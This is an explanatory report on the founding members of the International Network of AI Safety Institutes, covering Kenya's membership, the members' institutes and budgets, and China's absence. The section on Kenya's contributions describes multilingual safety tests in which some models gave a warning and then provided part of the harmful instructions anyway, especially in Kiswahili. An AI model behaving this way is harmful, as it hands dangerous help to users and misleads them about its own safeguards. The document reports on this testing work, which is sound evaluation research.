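# The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: who joined and who did not

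## How the ten members were chosen, and how Kenya came to be one of them

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) is a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI systems. Its ten founding members, which US officials called "initial members", launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In December 2025 the group changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

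An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that researches the risks of advanced AI, tests AI systems for those risks, or gives guidance about them. Its name need not include the word "safety". The first two grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. TIME reported that Britain and the United States each announced an institute there to gain the technical capacity to evaluate the newest models themselves. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed early in 2024, and Canada and South Korea then announced plans for their own, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, written shortly before the Network first met.

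Once several governments were doing the same kind of work, they had reason to coordinate, because small differences in method can change a test's result and specialists are scarce. The members agreed on four areas of joint work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and global inclusion and information sharing. The list comes from the fact sheet that NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, published for the launch, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch …* (2024).

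### From Seoul to San Francisco

In 2024 a government could sign the declaration that first proposed a network, become a founding member, or send people to a meeting, and doing one did not mean doing the others. Germany and Italy signed but did not become members, while Kenya became a member without signing. According to NIST, scientists from governments outside the Network were expected at the first meeting, but attending did not make their governments members.

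Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the declaration on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to Bletchley. The UK government published it as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The leaders commended the new institutes, listed ways they might cooperate, such as sharing information about models and building evaluations together, and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The text does not create a body or define "key partners".

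On the same day Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced that her department would help launch such a network and convene it near San Francisco later that year. *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes the intended members as AI safety institutes and other government-backed scientific offices that worked on AI safety and were "committed to international cooperation". It names five bodies with which the American institute already worked: the institutes of the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and the EU's AI Office. Kenya was not among them, nor were France, Australia and South Korea.

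A day later, ministers from a much larger group of countries, this time including Kenya, adopted a second, broader text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

| Text | Date | Governments named |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US (11) |
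| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | All of the above, plus Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates (28) |
| US announcement of the initial members | 18 September 2024 | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US (10) |
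| Mission statement | 21 November 2024 | The same ten, with the European Commission acting for the EU |

The list of ten appeared on 18 September 2024, when Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, announced the first meeting. The U.S. Department of Commerce published the list in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce …* (2024), and the date comes from NIST's copy of the same release (2024). The ten members were Kenya and all the signatories of the Statement of Intent except Germany and Italy, nine of the original eleven.

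Germany and Italy therefore have a place in the Network only through the EU. France, also an EU member state, has its own seat as well as representation through the Commission. Neither the September release nor the November fact sheet explains the difference. In May 2024, two French research institutions announced a national programme for evaluating AI models. This may have helped France's case, but that is a guess. In the CSIS paper, Allen and Adamson wrote that Kenya would "instead" be the final member at this stage, as though it had replaced Germany and Italy. The official texts don't mention a replacement, although the list of members changed between May and September.

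The two US departments held the meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. (Allen and Adamson, writing beforehand, gave the dates as 21 and 22 November.)

### What the founding texts require of a member

The membership criteria require very little. The mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes members as technical organisations and as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". A government could therefore take part through an existing office, without founding an institute, so long as it gave the office a mandate. Under the slightly narrower wording of the September release, each member would send experts from its institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office".

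None of the founding texts sets out how a government applies, who decides, or what level of skill or money it must bring. The United States became the first chair, and NIST announced that members would discuss "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" in San Francisco. CSIS had already listed membership among its nine open questions, asking whether the Network would remain a closed group of high-capacity countries or admit any country that wanted to join. According to CSIS, the Seoul text set no formal leadership or voting rules, and the Network ran on consensus by default. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo counted ten members "with more underway" but did not name the others.

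The public record lists the ten members but does not explain how they were chosen. The US government probably had the largest say, since it proposed and hosted the meeting, chaired the group and published the list. In September, Raimondo spoke of working with "our allies and like-minded partners". Kenya fits that description less obviously than the other nine members, which had all signed the Statement of Intent and most of which had an institute or firm plans for one.

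### Looking for a reason for Kenya's inclusion

The September release, the fact sheet and the mission statement do not explain why Kenya was chosen, and Kenyan state media did not either. *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, by the national broadcaster KBC, quotes Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, who led the delegation and called Kenya "a founding member of this global initiative". Thigo spoke of avoiding fragmented governance that could hold back innovation, which is close to a sentence in the American fact sheet. Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, a report for the state news agency, also describes what Kenya joined but not how it came to be asked. Any account of the choice is therefore an inference, and three are plausible.

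Relations between Washington and Nairobi were unusually warm in 2024. On 23 May, the day after ministers adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, President William Ruto was at the White House on a state visit. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President William Ruto of Kenya* (2024), the two presidents said they intended to set up a Strategic Dialogue on AI, and Biden declared his intention to make Kenya a Major Non-NATO Ally, the first in sub-Saharan Africa. Munga's *A New Chapter in U.S.-Kenya Relations Links Silicon Valley and Silicon Savannah* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, described technology cooperation as central to the visit. Less than four months later, the US government published a list of the Network's members that included Kenya. The timing is consistent with a link, but the presidents' passage on AI doesn't mention the Network. The passage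 and the Network's papers both use the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but this is weak evidence of a link because the phrase was stock language of the Biden administration.

Kenya had also made itself visible at the United Nations, and Opoku argues in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* that this was deliberate. Thigo joined the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in October 2023, one of six Africans among its 39 members, and in March 2024 Kenya was an original co-sponsor of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. That same month Ruto appointed Thigo as technology envoy, which Opoku calls the first post of its kind in Africa. A host government looking for an African partner would have found an official with a mandate and some standing in the subject. However, Opoku's article is admiring, and several of the achievements it lists came too late to explain why Kenya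 was chosen, including the national AI strategy it launched in March 2025 and the resolution on AI and the environment it steered through the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025.

The Network's stated interest in inclusion may also help explain Kenya's membership. In the mission statement, its members recognise "the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity" and hope that countries "at all stages of development" will share in the benefits of AI. A group of nine rich economies would have had trouble presenting itself that way. The members adopted this statement two months after Kenya had appeared on the list, so Kenya's presence may have influenced the wording. But the leaders in Seoul had already written of sharing the benefits of AI "equitably around the globe".

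The wish for inclusion can explain why the Network wanted a member from Africa, or from a poorer country, but not why it chose Kenya, because Nigeria and Rwanda had signed the same Ministerial Statement. Kenya's ties with Washington and its envoy's standing help explain that choice. Both probably mattered, but the American relationship probably mattered more than the UN work because the Americans drew up the invitation. Confirming this would require the correspondence between the two governments from the summer of 2024.

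### An envoy's office, and a "Kenya AISI"

When Kenya joined, it had no dedicated institute, meaning a body that a government creates or names specifically for AI safety work. CSIS noted in 2024 that Kenya and Australia had yet to say clearly whether they would establish one. Kenya did have Thigo's office, which Opoku describes as part of the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs, working as a diplomatic mission for new technologies. The office is government mandated in the mission statement's sense, but it is harder to call it a "scientific office", the term in the September release.

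It is hard to establish whether Kenya has created an institute since then. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reported that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office, and proposed founding an African one. Kenya's own plans point to other kinds of body. The OECD's summary of the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) includes a call for "AI risk and safety mechanisms" but does not mention an institute. The AI bill of 2026 would set up an independent AI Commissioner, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). On 30 June 2026 the cabinet formed a standing committee on AI, and a draft policy proposes a steering committee, a statutory council and a secretariat. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from Strathmore University in Nairobi,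 covers all of these and mentions no safety institute.

However, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) refer throughout *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* to a "Kenya AISI". They credit it with a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, but not with dedicated computing power. They cite no law, decree or announcement establishing it. Adan and Wiaterek also co-authored the 2025 paper that found no such body anywhere in Africa. Either something changed in Kenya between the two papers, or the later one uses the name for whichever team does Kenya's work in the Network.

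Stephanie Kasaon, one of four apparently Kenyan contributors to the Network's joint tests, also co-signed the 2025 paper, with an affiliation to an organisation called AI Action Lab. Another contributor, Michael Michie, shares a name with the head of a private technology firm who appears in The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. If they are the same person, Kenya has staffed its part in the tests at least partly from outside the civil service. That would suggest a team that the envoy's office assembled for the tests rather than an institute with a building and a budget, though the evidence is thin.

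### What Kenya has contributed

Kenya's contribution to the Network is easier to document than its institution. The Network has published three joint testing exercises, in which members test the same models together, mainly to improve their methods. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, which American, British and Singaporean staff led as a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. The American institute tested a model's general knowledge in 14 languages, and the model did substantially better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in that analysis.

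Named Kenyan staff took part in the second exercise, early in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members tested two openly available models in ten languages to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. A third model graded the answers, and human annotators checked the grades. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. The Kenyan team annotated the answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the analysis of them. In Kiswahili, as in several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Invented or garbled text was also more common in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu than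 in languages with more training data. Finding such problems depends on fluent readers, and no other founding member was an obvious source of fluent Kiswahili readers.

The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, and Kenya played a larger part than before. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) took most of its tasks from public collections, but the Kenyan team wrote ten new ones, along with their simulated tools. These made up ten of the 79 tasks on fraud, which included phishing and impersonation. The team also translated material into Kiswahili, annotated results and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. France was the only other participant outside the two leading institutes to contribute new tasks.

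Kenya has no documented record of running a model in any of these exercises. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform, wrote the annotation guides and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues, who coded every member's role, centrally argue that Kenya gained a say in what the Network tests but not the means to run or repeat a test itself. They class its part even in the third exercise as "extractive collaboration", with "minimal" independence. That label seems harsh for a team that wrote its own tasks and signed the resulting papers. Their data also show no documented model runs for Canada, so the pattern does not simply follow national wealth. They acknowledge that the reports may leave roles out, and that Kenya may have chosen this division of labour.

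Still, one result from the third exercise partly supports their worry. The language models used as graders disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and in most risk categories the disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan team could judge Kiswahili well, but it did not control the scoring tools.

### Kenya as a representative of Africa or the Global South

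Kenya is the only African member, and its officials and admirers have emphasized this. Opoku presents Kenya as a bridge between the African Union's AI strategy, which Kenya's own strategy aligns with, and the bodies where governments work out international norms. The fraud tasks are the best concrete evidence for this view, since they added risks that Kenyans had identified to a test that would otherwise have relied on collections made elsewhere.

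None of the founding texts gives Kenya a mandate to speak for anyone else. By Opoku's figures, Kenya is also untypical of Africa, where only 16 countries had a national AI strategy by July 2025 and more than 30 had no clear plan. Segun and colleagues, writing after Kenya had joined, still judged that African perspectives had "not been meaningfully integrated" into global work on AI safety. They stress how much the continent varies in language, culture and economy, and their concerns extend well beyond fraud to lost jobs, manipulated elections and dependence on foreign cloud providers. One delegation could hardly represent all of that, and Kiswahili is the only African language in the second and third exercises.

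Kenya has an even weaker claim to represent the Global South, a loose term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Mexico, Indonesia, the Philippines and India all joined Kenya in the Ministerial Statement, but none of them is a founding member. The Network has also tested models in Hindi and Telugu without the participation of any Indian institution, and in Yoruba without any from Nigeria.

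## How the members' institutes differ

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes admits both dedicated institutes and "government mandated offices", which are existing ministries, regulators, laboratories or envoys' offices that represent a member. The office of Kenya's technology envoy, for example, represented Kenya.

The UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Canada had opened dedicated institutes by the time the members adopted the statement on 21 November 2024. South Korea opened one six days later. The EU, France, Australia and Kenya relied on designated offices. France and Australia have since announced their own institutes. As of late 2026, the EU is the only member that clearly still relies on a designated office, while Kenya's position is uncertain.

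| Member | Host body | Type in November 2024 | Latest known name and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Science ministry; Cabinet Office from 2026 | Dedicated institute | AI Security Institute since February 2025 |
| US | NIST, part of the Department of Commerce | Dedicated institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation from June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since autumn 2026 |
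| Japan | Information Technology Promotion Agency | Dedicated institute | Japan AI Safety Institute; no change of name known |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Dedicated institute (existing centre with a new role) | Singapore AI Safety Institute, active in July 2026 |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Dedicated institute, about to open | Korean AI Safety Institute; no change of name known |
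| Canada | Federal innovation ministry, with research partners | Dedicated institute, newly open | Canadian AI Safety Institute, active in July 2026 |
| France | Coalition of state research, testing and security bodies | Designated office (an evaluation programme) | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) since early 2025 |
| EU | European Commission | Designated office (a unit of the EU AI Office) | EU AI Office, with powers of enforcement since August 2026 |
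| Australia | None at the launch; later the federal industry department | Designated office | Australian AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025 |
| Kenya | Office of the special envoy on technology | Designated office | Unclear: some researchers refer to a "Kenya AISI", but no founding act is known |

The entries for Japan, South Korea and Australia are less certain than the rest. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes the Network's July 2026 list, which gives members by country or bloc and does not name the institutes of those three countries.

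### Hard cases

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest looked for three features: a technical government institution, a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. They found all three in the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they called the "first wave". They treated the EU's office as distinct, Singapore's and Canada's institutes as "potentially similar", and France's as a possible new trend. Their table of seven jurisdictions did not include South Korea, Australia or Kenya.

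An institute's host is a poor guide to its type. Britain and the United States set up new bodies, while Japan put its institute inside an existing agency. The American institute also sits inside an existing agency, NIST, and CSIS grouped all three together as parts of agencies or ministries concerned with technology and standards. CSIS placed the Japanese institute in the Information Technology Promotion Agency, while Araujo and colleagues placed it under the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. The two accounts are compatible if the agency employs the staff and the council oversees the policy.

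Singapore is harder to classify because its government gave the job to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, instead of founding an institute. The centre counts as a dedicated institute here because the government named it the country's AI safety institute in May 2024. If the definition required a new organisation, Singapore would be among the designated offices, although it has been one of the Network's most active members. South Korea also chose a research organisation, ETRI, but created a new institute within it.

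The Canadian and French institutes each combine several organisations. In Canada, a small office in the federal innovation ministry works with the National Research Council and with CIFAR, a research charity that runs much of the scientific programme. At the launch, France had only its evaluation programme of May 2024, which CSIS noted did not yet have the official title of a safety institute. CSIS guessed that an announcement might come at the Paris summit of February 2025, and the French government announced INESIA shortly before the summit. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the two institutions behind the earlier programme (the metrology laboratory LNE and the computer science institute Inria) and a government team of digital experts. It has no legal personality of its own, but it is reasonable to count it as a dedicated institute because it has a name, a mandate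 and a programme.

The EU AI Office was new in 2024, but the Commission created it to carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. One of its units works on safety. That unit does much of what an institute does, including evaluating general-purpose models, but it is part of a regulator. Under the definition used here, the office is therefore a designated office, even though it was larger than most of the institutes.

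Australia had no institute at the launch, but NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the event records that CSIRO, the national science agency, was putting 2.2 million Australian dollars (about US$1.4 million) a year into research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. South Korea promised US$1.8 million a year for four years for similar work.

Kahn (2026), in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute …*, wrote that other governments had set up at least ten bodies on the British model "from Kenya to Canada". That is true only if a designated office counts as an institute.

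### New names in London and Washington

The two oldest institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* links the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announces a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

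The American changes went further in tone. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S. …* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre would be industry's main point of contact in the government. It would also test for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign adversaries' AI systems.

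This name gave the American centre the abbreviation CAISI, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute already used. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in official use. By early November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, which still differs from the Canadian abbreviation by only one letter. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for the centre, which are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

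The American interest in national security predates the Trump administration. At the network's launch in November 2024, the Biden administration announced a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, led by the institute and with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency. The main changes in 2025 were in the government's attitude to regulation and to foreign competitors.

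The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the …*, that the government had hired a director for the American centre in April and fired them within days, and that the next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was acting as director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared political interference with the centre's findings, though others thought the connection might bring it more prominence and money.

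According to the same report, the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of how safely AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August. The centre has still published guidance, as distinct from test results. On 24 November it released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. NIST also lists recent guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

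Britain's institute has kept its name since 2025 but changed its place in government. Kahn reported in August 2026 that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, had abolished the science ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. On 30 November, the institute's website still described it as part of the science ministry, on the page carrying the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The website text is probably out of date, since the Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) in September.

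### Money and staff

In 2024 CSIS found that most members' annual budgets were near $10 million and that the more established institutes employed about 20 to 30 people, most of them technical experts. Britain's budget was much larger, at about £50 million ($65 million) a year. The EU's safety unit was likely to have about 50 staff. These numbers came partly from private conversations with officials, and they don't always match other accounts. Araujo and colleagues reported only about a dozen staff at the American institute. They also listed British funding of £100 million until 2030, which may be the sum the government gave the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, in 2023.

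Some of the other figures from that year don't belong in a ranking because they measure different things. Singapore's $37 million was set-up money from 2022, before the Digital Trust Centre took on its new role, and the EU's €46.5 million was also for setting up. Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars covers five years, or roughly US$7 million a year, compared with an American budget of $10 million.

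Usable budget figures for 2026 exist only for Britain and the United States. The Associated Press put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, the same as in 2024 and about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The Biden administration had asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for the American institute and related work on AI in the 2025 financial year, and leading AI companies had lobbied Congress to give the institute permanent legal status. Two years later the centre had neither the extra money nor the legal status. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but committee approval is an early stage in passing a law.

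The gap is set to widen, because the British government promised the institute a further £120 million ($161 million) in October 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) reports. The money was part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Even if the government spread it over four years, each year's share would be about four times the American centre's whole allocation.

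A small budget matters less to an institute that can draw on the resources of a large host organisation. The American centre works with the rest of NIST and with the defence and energy departments, and its $10 million budget doesn't include their resources. Budget figures may also understate the resources of the institutes in Singapore and South Korea, which are part of bigger research organisations.

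### Why the EU is different

CSIS compared the members' stated functions under nine headings. Most members intended to perform the first seven functions, which included research, building test tools, testing AI systems and publishing guidelines. Only the EU AI Office was also responsible for investigating breaches of the law.

The other institutes depend on companies' cooperation. Kahn points out that AI companies have agreed to let the British institute test many of their most advanced models before release, and the American centre also works through voluntary agreements. A company could generally withdraw from its agreement without breaking the law. Araujo and colleagues report that critics worry this closeness to industry could affect the institutes' impartiality. The arrangement also has advantages, since companies may show more to a body that cannot punish them, and they often publish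 the British institute's findings alongside their new models.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission, through the AI Office, to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office is the main enforcer for the most advanced general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce much of the Act, so Araujo and colleagues slightly overstated the office's role when they wrote that it regulates the whole AI market in the EU.

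A testing method that the members agree on would therefore be advice in London or Singapore, but in Brussels it could help decide whether a company has met a legal duty. CSIS anticipated this in 2024, when the AI Office was due to draw up codes of practice for developers of the largest models, almost all of them American. It suggested that the office might borrow from the Network's work, and gave this as a reason for the United States to take part.

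One of the six tasks in the American centre's present instructions is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The Network includes both a regulator of American AI companies and a body whose job is partly to protect those companies from foreign regulators. The members have so far limited their joint publications to the science of measurement, where the two can agree more easily.

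### Who leads and who writes

Differences in capacity were visible from the start, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot joint test. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so an institute needed no special agreement with the company to examine it. The test covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model adds things that are not in the text it was asked to work from. Even techniques for making the model run more efficiently affected the results.

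All three lead institutes had relevant work to build on. Britain had released Inspect and Singapore had released Project Moonshot, both sets of tools for testing language models, and the American institute had published guidance on misuse. At about the same time, CSIS recommended that these three take on more responsibility and that members such as Kenya and Australia contribute in more specialised ways. It also argued that members who invested more should have a greater say.

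The United States chaired the Network at first, but Britain was the Network Coordinator in 2026 and took charge of writing its guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Americans kept considerable influence. They hosted the members' meeting in San Diego in December 2025, which led to a list of agreed practices in February 2026: evaluators should set clear objectives, report their methods openly, check the quality of their results, and consider different languages and cultures. The Network's first full guidance document, completed in July 2026, builds on a NIST publication about automated testing.

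The two governments presented the February list differently, though the technical recommendations were the same. The British institute wrote of building trust and of a shared understanding of AI systems. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the American centre took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

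The writing has also spread to members other than the original leaders. The February list had left five questions open, and in July 2026 three members published papers on three of them. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI system, including the tools and settings around a model, and recommended combining fixed rules, AI graders and human judges. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. INESIA addressed limited resources, advising evaluators to begin by asking what decision a test would inform, and to run tests that need few resources before deciding whether more demanding ones were worthwhile.

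Three short papers are too few to rank the members by, but they don't fit well with any simple ordering by type. France's institute is a coalition without legal personality, Canada's has a modest budget, and Singapore's began as a university research centre. Araujo and colleagues placed Japan in the first wave with Britain and the United States, but Japan wrote none of the three papers.

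## Why China and India are not members

China and India, the world's two most populous countries, are not members of the Network. Both took part in the summits that led to it, and both announced counterparts to the AI safety institutes in early 2025. Analysts discussed China's absence in 2024, so there are several explanations to test, but there is much less evidence about why India is absent.

### What China signed and attended

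Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led a Chinese delegation to Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite some fierce opposition to China's participation. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on the safety of the most advanced AI, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

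Six months later, Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit, where the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments for developers. The Chinese government signed neither the Seoul Statement of Intent nor the broader Ministerial Statement. Its absence from the Statement of Intent may not have been China's choice. Only ten countries and the EU endorsed that text, far fewer than took part in the summit, so the hosts had probably settled the list of signatories in advance. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, an article Elmgren and Guest published in the week of the San Francisco meeting, gives the opposite impression by describing the text as a joint statement for the countries attending.

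The US government left China off its list of members in September 2024 but did not rule out Chinese participation in the November meeting in San Francisco. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said officials were still working out "exactly who else might come in terms of scientists". She said every country should be able to agree on the dangers of applying AI to nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, and work together to prevent them. ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, which carried the interview, includes no explanation from her of why China was not a member. DigiChina reports that individual experts from Chinese institutions joined some of the November sessions, but China had no formal membership.

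### Three explanations for China's absence

DigiChina recorded three explanations that observers had been discussing in private. China might have been slow to create an institute because of bureaucratic friction or a lack of precedent for such a body. The organisers might have wanted to exclude China and work with "like-minded" partners. Or Chinese officials might have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina posed all three as questions and concluded that the true story "remains unclear".

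There is good evidence that China was slow to set up a national institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, found no sign of plans for one before June 2024, when several Chinese speakers at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference welcomed the idea. In July, Andrew Yao, China's most eminent computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly called for an institute that could join the growing network. Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival local bodies, each hoping to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The Beijing body abbreviated its name to "Beijing-AISI" and received a visit from the British institute in October 2024. Rumours of an official national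 institute continued for the rest of the year, but none was announced.

The evidence that the organisers preferred to leave China out is less direct. Elmgren and Guest say that China "wasn't invited" to San Francisco, and they describe Washington as generally unenthusiastic about engaging with Beijing. Some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China even to Bletchley. Raimondo's talk of "allies and like-minded partners" in September also suggests a preference for leaving China out. But the American and Chinese governments had met in May 2024 to discuss AI risk and safety. The Biden administration seems to have been willing to talk to Chinese officials separately, and to have Chinese scientists at some sessions, without offering China membership.

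The explanation that China feared being refused membership is the hardest to check, because it concerns what Chinese officials privately thought. Elmgren and Guest found it plausible. Safety institutes were so closely associated with Britain and America that Japan's official name for its own is the English words spelled out in Japanese characters. China had ambitions to lead in AI governance, so it would have been humiliating to copy that model in order to join a Western-led network and then be turned away.

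These explanations are compatible. If Chinese officials expected the United States to block them, they had less reason to settle the quarrel over who should run a national institute, and the delay then gave the organisers an easy reason not to invite China.

### The Chinese argument against exclusion

Two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, two Chinese scholars argued in the state-owned newspaper China Daily that China was absent from groups like the network because it wanted to distance itself from "Global West-centric efforts to set global norms" while the rules for a new technology were still taking shape, not because it was indifferent to AI safety (Li and Li, 2024, *Can't leave China out of AI*). They wanted the United Nations to be the main forum, with a greater voice for developing countries, and noted that more than 140 countries had supported a Chinese-led resolution on AI in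 the General Assembly. They ended by insisting that China "must not be excluded" from setting global norms for AI.

The argument about legitimacy is serious because ten governments that agree on how to test AI may in practice be setting a standard for everyone else, and China has some of the world's leading developers. However, the article describes China both as excluded and as choosing to keep its distance, and these explanations conflict. Deliberate withdrawal also fits poorly with China's conduct. Elmgren and Guest observed that, although China called for work to go through the UN, it had shown "a clear preference" for keeping a seat in smaller Western-led groups. The article also presents two scholars' own views, not an official account of why China stayed out.

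### Whether China needed an institute

DigiChina judged that the lack of an institute had at least partly kept China from joining, but membership did not require one. Australia and Kenya had no institute at the launch either, and both became founding members, as Elmgren and Guest pointed out at the time. A government also did not need to have endorsed the Statement of Intent, since Kenya had not.

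China also had organisations that could have served as a designated office. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory already evaluated AI systems. Elmgren and Guest thought either could have spoken with some authority to the British or American institute about testing whether AI helps non-experts make biological weapons.

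China's lack of an AI safety institute probably did make an invitation more awkward. Kenya had an obvious representative in its technology envoy, whereas several Chinese bodies wanted the role, and a foreign institute would have had to decide which of them had influence in Beijing. But the organisers could have invited the Chinese government and let it choose its own delegation, as Britain had done for Bletchley. The American attitude to China therefore probably mattered more than the missing institute.

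### CnAISDA

China launched a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions. DigiChina listed eight, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Beijing-AISI was not one of them, although its head, Zeng Yi, is among CnAISDA's experts. According to Singer and colleagues, the coalition meant that the government did not have to choose among the rival bodies.

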